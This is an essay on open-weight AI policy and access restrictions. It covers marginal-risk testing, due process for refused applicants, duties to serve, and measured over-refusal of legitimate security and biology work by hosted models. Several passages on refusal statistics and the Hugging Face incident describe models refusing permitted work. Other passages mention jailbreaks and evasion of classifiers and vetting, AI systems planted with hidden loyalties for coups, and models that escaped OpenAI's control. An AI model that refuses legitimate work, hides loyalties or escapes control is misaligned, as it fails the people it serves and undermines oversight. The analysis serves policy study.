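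Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance. It had never released an open-weight model and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheap competition was unwelcome. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile states. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

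Both sides have a financial stake, so the number of signatures is better evidence that businesses want cheap models they can control than that open models are safe.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safety test that doesn't rely on anyone's motives. It assesses marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with an open model than they already could with closed models, older software or a web search. The table applies the test's six steps to one of the paper's examples, using AI to find software flaws automatically. The last column updates the inputs with the evidence on Mythos Preview, Glasswing and GLM-5.3 from the previous section.

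| Step | Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states find flaws to exploit | The same people, with models that also write working exploits |
| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Closed models on general sale also find many flaws |
| 3. Defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own scans | The same, plus programmes such as Glasswing |
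| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by early October Lambert knew of no serious attack attributed to it |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | True where they have staff, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported |
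| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and stronger models do not upset the balance | Glasswing's head start over open models lasted about five months |

In 2024 the result was a low marginal risk. That result no longer seems reliable, mainly because the inputs to steps 4 and 6 have changed. Even in 2024, the test did not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models run on an ordinary laptop and let non-experts target a specific person.

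How much an open model helps an attacker depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 offers an attacker far more than the tools of 2024 did, but once GLM-5.3 is public, another open model of the same strength adds almost nothing. Anthropic argued similarly when the US government restricted its models in June. The Next Web reports that the company called the capability in question widely available and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that had it.

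The test can justify any release if it is used carelessly. Ten successive models may each add little risk over the one before but add a lot together. A fair assessment would therefore also compare each release with a world in which developers had held back the whole series. The framework allows for more than one baseline, but its creators say it cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed had left out steps of the framework, so those six could not establish that open models added to the risk, and they did not establish that the models were safe either.

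### Computers, the internet and electricity

Advocates often compare AI to technologies that societies chose to leave open, of which the personal computer is the closest match. The writer Cory Doctorow argues on his blog, Pluralistic, that nobody knows how to make a computer that can run some programs but not others. Companies instead sell computers that could run a forbidden program but are designed to refuse, which means treating the owner as a potential attacker. Most safeguards on AI models are refusals of this kind. But a capable model supplies much of the skill that a computer's owner would otherwise need. Developers may also be able to train a general model that lacks some dangerous knowledge, whereas on Doctorow's account nobody knows how to limit a computer in a comparable way.

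Konwinski prefers a comparison with the internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close it, but it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on. However, a frontier model is expensive to replace, whereas a protocol is a set of rules for connecting machines that costs almost nothing to copy and use. Open protocols also did not stop a handful of companies from dominating search and social media, as Brooks's own complaint about dependence on them shows.

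Electricity is the weakest analogy for open models. Brooks and Konwinski both mention it, but most households buy power through a meter from a company that operates under public rules and can cut them off. This arrangement is closer to a guaranteed right to use a hosted model than to owning the weights. A wiring fault also rarely harms anyone far from the building, whereas a model that helped someone start an epidemic could harm people everywhere.

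### If one release is enough

An engineered pandemic is the hardest case for advocates of openness. Howard observes that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect. This is true, but it offers little reassurance if a single malicious group could start a pandemic. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, and that a defence would take years even in the best case. Nobody could recall openly released weights in the meantime.

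One reply is to secure the equipment and materials needed to turn knowledge into a weapon. If a benchtop DNA printer can produce a dangerous pathogen, Howard would secure the printers, which is a big job but a smaller one than controlling the world's computers. Brooks would have gene synthesis suppliers control who gets dangerous materials. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and cite two studies that found no significant advantage from language models over internet access. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

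Hardening is worth doing whether or not models are open, since closed models leak and people evade their safeguards. But it would be unwise to rely on every printer being secure before the next capable model comes out. Howard advised against hurrying partly because "We have time", and cited an estimate of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That reassurance now looks weak.

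A second reply is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Deliberate attacks defeat the safeguards that developers usually add near the end of training, as with GLM-5.3, and even ordinary retraining with no bad intent can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results from filtering the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood hostile retraining on up to 300 million tokens, and harmless retraining did not bring the knowledge back. They were the most resistant models in all but one of the comparisons.

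This is the most encouraging technical result for open weights, though it probably suits biology better than security. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens and still have a good general model, but finding software flaws takes many of the same skills as writing software. A user could also give the model the missing documents. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as another promising approach. Such methods make a model safer only if its developer chooses to use them.

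The remaining reply is to release open models later. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a lag of one or two years so that the world can evaluate and prepare for the largest risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the actual lag at only about six months and says it has been steady for several years. Brooks opposes rules that would keep open models behind the frontier, arguing that everyone would then depend on a few companies for the best AI.

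Brooks and Amodei are closer on testing. Brooks would, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. They disagree about how much risk should stop a release, and neither proposal would bind a developer in a country without such a rule. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten its people too.

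## The case for restrictions bound by public rules

Brooks and Amodei disagree about when a developer should be able to release a model. Some people take a middle position on a separate question, who may use the model after its release. They accept that an operator or a government may restrict a few dangerous abilities, but they presume access to everything else, so applicants would not have to show that they deserve it. Anyone who refuses an applicant would have to give a good reason under public rules, and someone independent could overrule the refusal.

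Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the RUSI analysis, sees reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but objects that nobody has settled who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, or what people can do if they are denied access. She wants shared standards based on old principles of information security, such as least privilege (giving users only the access their task needs), data minimisation, time limits and proportionality. She applies these principles mainly to the US government's early access to new models under an executive order of June 2026. Her argument also supports applying them to citizens, but she does not work out how.

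In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) comes closer to the citizen's position. She allows that Anthropic may have been right to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but objects that a single private firm made the decision without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone.

### Exclusive access as a danger

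Safety can be a reason not to keep a powerful model in few hands, though it is usually given as a reason to do so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that senior people in an AI company or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could then use these abilities to build up power until they could stage a coup.

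Exclusive access also increases the danger from AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader and from systems with a hidden loyalty. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same research, describes how a head of state could use an AI system's advice to deploy loyal AI in the army, and how a chief executive could use AI research skills to plant a loyalty that nobody else can detect. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of its competitors. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, auditing them for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

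*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to Project Glasswing. It calls the project a useful precedent because important defenders got the model before its general release. But a few private actors also decided who could prepare for a threat that might be as serious as an attack by a state.

This argument shows that a restriction can itself be dangerous, which is a reason to require whoever imposes one to justify it. It mostly supports sharing access among institutions that can check each other, such as courts, legislatures, rival companies and outside researchers. It is a much weaker case for giving access to individual builders, since a volunteer with a water-report program could do little to stop a coup. It also concerns much larger leads than that of Mythos Preview, whose hacking advantage over open models lasted only about five months.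 A duty to serve customers would also not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

### One refused maintainer

No operator or government runs the whole procedure described below. It combines what Hurel and Stanger ask for with ordinary rules of fair administration, and its deadlines are illustrative.

Suppose someone with no employer or institution behind them maintains a free image-decoding library that several thousand programs use. A stranger reports 30 possible flaws. The maintainer applies to a trusted access programme for a model that can write test exploits, because a working exploit is the quickest proof that a flaw is real.

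The maintainer can read the criteria before applying. They require the applicant to be a real person who controls the software in question, and they list several acceptable kinds of proof. A company might send its business registration. The maintainer has none, but can sign a message with the cryptographic key used to sign the library's releases. Publishing the criteria limits the operator's discretion, because any refusal has to rest on one of them.

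Stanger would require the identity check only for the most dangerous abilities and compares it to a driver's licence, which establishes who someone is without requiring their allegiance. To limit what is revealed, a separate verifier could inspect the maintainer's passport and send the operator only a confirmation and a random identifier. The operator could ban that identifier after misuse without learning the maintainer's name, and the verifier would never see the code. In a criminal investigation, a court could order the two to match their records.

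Stanger also wants an operator to show which software its machines run while having no view of its users' work. She says Apple's Private Cloud Compute already offers consumers this kind of verification. However, this design conflicts with keeping traffic for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. Classifiers could still run inside a sealed system, but staff could not investigate afterwards. A short period of retention is probably worth the loss of privacy for a model that writes exploits, but it is much harder to justify for someone summarising water reports.

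While waiting, the maintainer works with the generally available model, which stops when asked for an exploit. A notice rule would require the operator to disclose that it had limited the answer, under which category, and which model had replied. Anthropic already does much of this for Fable, and a legal duty would prevent it or a competitor from quietly dropping the practice. Notice is especially important in security work because a maintainer who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer may conclude that the code is safe.

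The operator then refuses the application. If it says only that the applicant "does not meet our requirements", the maintainer has nothing to correct. A proper reason includes the criterion, the evidence and what would change the result. Here the operator explains that someone replaced the library's signing key last month, so it cannot tell whether the applicant is the real maintainer or an attacker who has taken over the project. This concern is reasonable, and the maintainer can address it with a notice signed by the old key and statements from two long-standing contributors.

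If the operator still refuses, the case goes to a reviewer whom the operator does not employ and cannot dismiss. The reviewer sees the whole file, including anything too sensitive to show the applicant. The operator has to persuade the reviewer that the risk is real and that no milder measure would control it. A milder measure might be to let the model work only on this library, on the operator's machines and without a network connection. The reviewer decides within ten working days and can order the operator to grant access on those terms.

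A refusal upheld on appeal lapses after three months unless the operator renews it with current evidence. The restriction on the ability itself also needs an expiry date. Once attackers could download GLM-5.3, an operator still refusing maintainers would have had to explain what the refusals achieved. A restriction on designing viruses might deserve renewal many times, but the operator would have to justify it each time. RUSI's Hurel similarly asks whether the US government's 30 days of early access is the minimum a security review needs or just the period the parties could agree on.

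A single maintainer's appeal cannot show whether the operator generally treats individuals worse than companies. An outside auditor has to check that by comparing random samples of approvals, refusals and blocked outputs from both groups. Suppose 1,000 individual maintainers apply, two of them with bad intentions, and the vetting stops one of those two along with 50 honest applicants. Turning away 50 honest people to stop one attacker might be acceptable if the attacker could have done enormous damage and had no alternative tool, but nobody can judge that without knowing the numbers.

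### Duties to serve everyone

Due process protects someone who applies for access under the operator's rules, but an operator could write rules that exclude most people and then apply them fairly. Laws on railways, telephones and other utilities deal with this problem by imposing a duty to serve. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose using such laws for AI because a few firms control the chips, cloud computing and models that other companies build on.

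They describe several tools. Under equal-access rules, a platform must be open to everyone, "with limited exceptions", and must treat other businesses as it treats its own. Regulators traditionally also made firms file their prices publicly and charge everyone those prices. Otherwise, a company could agree to serve every customer but charge prohibitive prices to those it disliked. In some industries, regulators set the prices themselves, while allowing the firm a reasonable return on its investment.

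Structural separation is stricter, since it keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce than equal access, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. To enforce equal access, the regulator must examine individual prices and decisions, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

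They suggest that equal-access rules could cover foundation models (large general models that others build on) and their APIs, so that developers could adapt the models for new products. They also propose a common API across operators, which would let builders switch between companies' models with little rewriting, much as people keep their phone number when they change provider.

Under such a duty, an operator that sells both a coding assistant and an API could not reserve its best model for its own assistant. A ban on using Claude to develop competing models would also need a better justification than Anthropic's commercial interest. The duty would have less effect on published prices, because Anthropic already lists the same price for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

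However, the proposal mainly concerns competition between businesses, and it predates the restrictions of 2026. Narechania and Sitaraman do not say which safety exceptions they would allow, and electric utilities rarely have to consider whether a customer will use the power for something like an attack on a hospital. How much the duty would help a builder therefore depends heavily on the exceptions.

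### Good and bad reasons to refuse

Some exceptions are easy to accept. An operator may refuse to serve customers who do not pay, customers the law forbids it to serve, and customers it has good evidence have misused a model. It may also ration access to a model when it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, provided it follows a published rule.

Danger is a good reason for restricting access under narrower conditions. The operator should be able to name a serious harm, show that the model would let the applicant do materially more than other tools would, and explain why monitoring or partial access would not be enough. This is close to the rule Brooks proposes for governments that want to restrict open models, combined with the marginal risk test of Kapoor and colleagues. The operator can also fairly refuse to provide exploit-writing to an applicant who will not prove their identity,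 but should not refuse them help with an ordinary website for that reason.

Competing with the operator, criticizing it, and lacking an institution are all bad reasons to refuse someone access. The last needs stating because requirements for evidence can exclude people without an institution indirectly. If the operator accepts only a company registration as proof of good purpose, it excludes lone maintainers without ever deciding that they are dangerous.

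Restrictions based on nationality are harder to judge. A government may know things about hostile states that it cannot publish, and an operator has to obey even an unwise export order. But citizenship alone is a poor guide to a person's intentions. A reviewer with security clearance could at least check whether the evidence supports such a broad exclusion.

### Who could enforce the rules

The three best-known outside arrangements all concern models, so none of them deals with the maintainer's problem. Only the operator now makes decisions about individual people.

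| Enforcer | What it decides | What the refused maintainer could get |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Who may use a model, for what, and with which safeguards | At most a second look by the same company |
| An industry-funded standards body, as Demis Hassabis proposes | Whether a frontier model passes safety tests | Nothing |
| The EU's AI Office, under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | What information and model access a developer must give the regulator | Nothing directly |
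| A US federal court, under Anthropic's draft bill | Whether the government may block a model | Nothing against the operator, but some protection from a government ban |

An operator can act quickly and knows its own traffic, so it will probably make the initial decision under any system. But it is a poor judge of its own refusals, and if it creates its own overseer, it also controls what the overseer may review. Stanger uses Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. Facebook set up the board in 2020 to rule on content disputes, and the board's funding eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

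Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the industry to fund a common body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of a federal agency. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that the body identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of their abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including open and foreign ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

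Hassabis hopes that everyone will have access to AI's benefits, but his proposal contains no rule on whom an operator must serve. An operator could still refuse to serve the maintainer even if its model passed every test. FINRA runs an arbitration service in which investors bring claims against brokers, so an AI version could in principle hear complaints from users, but his plan does not currently include this.

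The EU has a regulator with published powers. As RUSI's Hurel explains, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. She contrasts this with the American executive order, whose threshold for early access is classified. But the EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. Articles 91 and 92 cover what officials and their experts may see, and they give a refused user no right to service. They show, though, that a legislature can specify in law who may inspect a model and on what authority. It could also specify who may inspect an operator's record of refusals, and on what authority.

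Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge in order to block a release. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026, and told Bloomberg that it represents the company's existing policy framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). When Anthropic published that framework in June, Quartz (2026) reported that it would give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. By contrast with the draft's court requirement, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described Amodei in July as wanting a federal agency that could block a release immediately.

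The draft bill sets strict conditions for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

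The draft would give developers much of the protection that the middle view would give users. The government would carry the burden of proof, an independent judge would decide, and the effect on people who rely on the model would count. Builders would benefit indirectly, because officials would find it harder to switch off a model that builders' tools depend on. But the draft would not require Anthropic to justify its own refusals to a judge.

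It is also unclear how far the indirect protection would go. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Yet Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the court procedure would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls (quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The government used an export control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it could issue another if it keeps that power.

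A workable system would probably divide responsibility among several bodies. A statute would set the duty to serve and the permitted exceptions, operators would decide applications, and an independent reviewer would hear appeals. A regulator with powers like those of the AI Office would audit the totals, and courts would resolve disputes about the law.

### Cost, delay, disclosure and capture

Reviewing refusals costs money, though perhaps less than operators might fear. Suppose 200,000 people a year apply for the most advanced security tools, a figure consistent with Anthropic's estimate of the need. If operators refuse a tenth of them and a tenth of those appeal, there would be 2,000 appeals. At five hours each, these would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. Large operators could afford even ten times that. Small ones might not, so the duty to review refusals should apply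 only above a certain size. Anthropic's June framework, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, among other conditions. Blocked outputs are too numerous for individual hearings, so their review would have to rely mainly on the audit.

Delay is a more serious problem. A maintainer who waits a month for a ruling may lose the chance to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, and a government that waits for a judge may leave a dangerous model online. Mowshowitz argues that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He also wants a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge in court, instead of the improvised one the government used on Fable 5.

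An emergency order is compatible with a presumption of access if it expires within days unless a court confirms it. Cimino replied to critics of the October draft that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to, but that the power also needs a guard against abuse. A short emergency order would meet both concerns better than the draft does, if officials could not simply reissue it.

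Published rules can also help attackers, who can avoid the words that trigger a classifier or forge the documents that pass vetting. Operators can reduce this risk by publishing the categories and standards but sharing detection methods only with the reviewer and the auditor. RUSI's Hurel accepts that governments may have to classify some criteria, but asks them to publish at least part of the framework. A refusal notice tells attackers that a safeguard detected them, though they could usually guess that from the missing answer. Some leakage is unavoidable, and it may justify shorter explanations for refusals involving biological weapons than for refusals sent to a software maintainer.

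Capture by the industry is the hardest of these problems to fix. In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who welcomed the plan. Their support could mean that the plan is sensible, or that the largest companies expect to be comfortable under a body they pay for. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he doesn't mention a seat for users.

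The Anthropic draft has a similar weakness. It would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and Hashim notes that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators. An auditor of access decisions would also be tempted to go easy on the operator if the operator chose and paid it, so a regulator should appoint the auditor and pay it from a levy on all large operators.

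Governments can also capture companies. RUSI's Hurel warns that without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with officials who can threaten its business and so shape what it offers and to whom. A company could cite a published standard when refusing such a demand. Hurel admits that standards bodies are slow, so she would start with minimum disclosure rules, a shared vocabulary and published criteria for trusted status, and leave formal standards for later.

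## How often safeguards and vetting stop legitimate builders

The most direct figure on how often safeguards interrupt people comes from Anthropic, which said when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Because Anthropic published the figure on launch day, the data must come from testing or early access. The figure includes both correct flags and false positives, and Anthropic did not say how many there were of each. It counts fallbacks to another model, so it would also miss any limit that an operator applied without switching models. The average can also fall because people whose work is often flagged, such as biologists, get frustrated and stop using Fable, which removes their flagged sessions from later totals.

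### Changes since the launch

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also limits the harm from many jailbreaks, because one that only slightly defeats the classifiers unlocks only requests inside the margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

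Three weeks after launching Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a classifier that made the model harder for programmers to use. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the classifier would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier interrupted programmers more often to block something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

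Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks (queries sent to Opus 5 instead) by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It meant the update to help with everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means, and with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

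An 85% cut can therefore leave some people with as many diverted conversations as before. If Fable had diverted 20 conversations a month each for a school biology teacher and a toxicologist, after the update it might divert none of the teacher's and all 20 of the toxicologist's. Legitimate toxicology is admittedly difficult to tell from dangerous work. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with such work could look much like a dangerous one.

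Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because that technique is more common among attackers, who often lack the source code. A hobbyist who wants to check the closed firmware of a home water meter also lacks the source code. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. To measure this, Anthropic used an AI model to identify which sampled sessions were purely defensive.

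The system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which is narrower than most users would expect. Diverting an honest toxicologist does not count, because Anthropic means to divert toxicology. Neither the August announcement nor the system card's account of the safeguards gives a new share of sessions to compare with the 5%. OpenAI acknowledged in February that restrictions on security work had "created friction for good-faith work", but did not say how often.

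### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much larger differences between kinds of work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task. By model, it ranged from 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

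| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests more often when the user mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the statements about authorisation from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so a model would be right to give such a claim little weight, but in these tests the claim seems to have made refusal more likely.

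This test used models from 2024 and counted vague answers as refusals, so its rates are not a reliable estimate for Fable. The pattern may well persist, though, since in October 2026 Anthropic still named malware analysis as work that its classifiers might interrupt on the generally available models.

Operators differ widely in how often their models refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026, before Fable existed, giving each model 141 requests for help with protein design five times. The requests came in 47 sets of three. Each set posed much the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through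 Anthropic's API than elsewhere, although the more cautious estimate gives a range of about 6 to 78 times.

A high refusal rate does not necessarily make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, here the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests, so its extra refusals appear to have fallen on harmless work. Even this measure probably understates the burden on legitimate users, because the risky category includes some legitimate research, such as work on a protein that binds to a toxin and might be the start of an antidote.

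*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They refused a significant share of routine research and also missed many concealed threats. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a harmless task with an alarming keyword could be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file got through. *BioTIER* (2026) argues for targeted refusals instead of blocking broad categories of biology or adopting a permissive policy that lets some dangerous information out. If refusals do depend this much on wording, better targeting could both help honest researchers and make misuse harder.

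### Why most flags fall on harmless users

Even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless people if malicious ones are rare. Suppose an operator handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It catches 95 malicious sessions and flags 39,996 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 420 is correct. The table shows results for other inputs. All the inputs, including those in this example, are invented.

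| Malicious sessions per million | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged (number) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 95 | 39,996 | 1 in 422 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 95 | about 4,000 | 1 in 43 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 9,500 | 39,600 | 1 in 5 |

The classifier may still be worth using despite these ratios. In the first row, it interrupts 421 harmless sessions for each malicious one it catches. If each interruption wastes ten minutes, users lose about 70 hours per catch. That loss is justified if the catch prevents an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker just switches to an open model.

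Even a low rate of wrongful flags also adds up over repeated use. If each session has an independent 4% chance of a wrongful flag, a builder has an 87% chance of at least one in 50 sessions (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

But real flags are not independent, because they depend on the subject, and most of a builder's sessions may concern the same project. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals clustered among similar requests. For each request, they looked at the ten others closest in meaning. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when the original request was refused and 12.3% when it was not.

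Suppose 1,000 builders have 50 sessions each, and 2,000 of those sessions, or 4%, are wrongly flagged. If the flags fell at random, about 870 builders would get at least one, and hardly anyone would get more than seven. But if 50 of the builders make security tools and get 36 flags each, the other 950 share the remaining 200, and about four in five of them never see one. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the model is close to useless for 50 people and works almost perfectly for everyone else.

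Refusals disrupt automated tools more than they disrupt people. A person can rephrase a question, but Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can end a whole chain of automated design work. They cite an earlier test of agents doing this kind of work, in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face ran into safeguards in July 2026 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's escaped models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into part of its production systems.

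Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion by connecting signals from different security logs. Staff then used AI agents to go through the intruder's entire log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face staff responding to an attack first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels used to control the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, according to Hugging Face, they cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. With AI agents, they did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack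 data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

The first disclosure did not name the models that had failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face identified them in a longer account as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", though some requests evidently got through.

Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing the feedback with the providers. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and vet it before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that defenders should test hosted models on real malicious material before they need them.

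Hugging Face's restraint seems right, since one case cannot show how often this happens or how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. But Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to cope, because it had the hardware and staff to change models during an emergency. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller open model would be enough for people without that hardware, and the incident does not show whether it would.

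Vetting Hugging Face after the attack would probably have come too late. The company needed an answer within hours, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives a target of two business days for a decision. In July, Anthropic's verification programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable.

### How verification works

Builders can avoid some blocks by proving who they are and what they do. The table lists Anthropic's current terms for builders doing security work on their own systems. Claude's free plan does not qualify, so applicants need a paid plan, an API account with billing set up, or access through a linked cloud account or another company's platform.

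| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, a description of the work, multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing, stronger login, company-controlled devices, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, a need that Red Team Access does not meet, further device controls | None |

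A lone researcher who wants to develop exploits therefore needs an organisation. Small testing firms have one fairly easy route, because a single recent credit in the firm's own name in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities can serve as the evidence of professional work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

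The technical requirements may put off more individuals than the identity check does. From 15 December, people with Defense Access must use a phishing-resistant login method, and their programs can no longer authenticate with API keys. Anthropic recommends that programs get short-lived credentials from an identity service instead. Companies on large cloud platforms often have such a system already, but setting one up is a lot of work for someone running a script at home.

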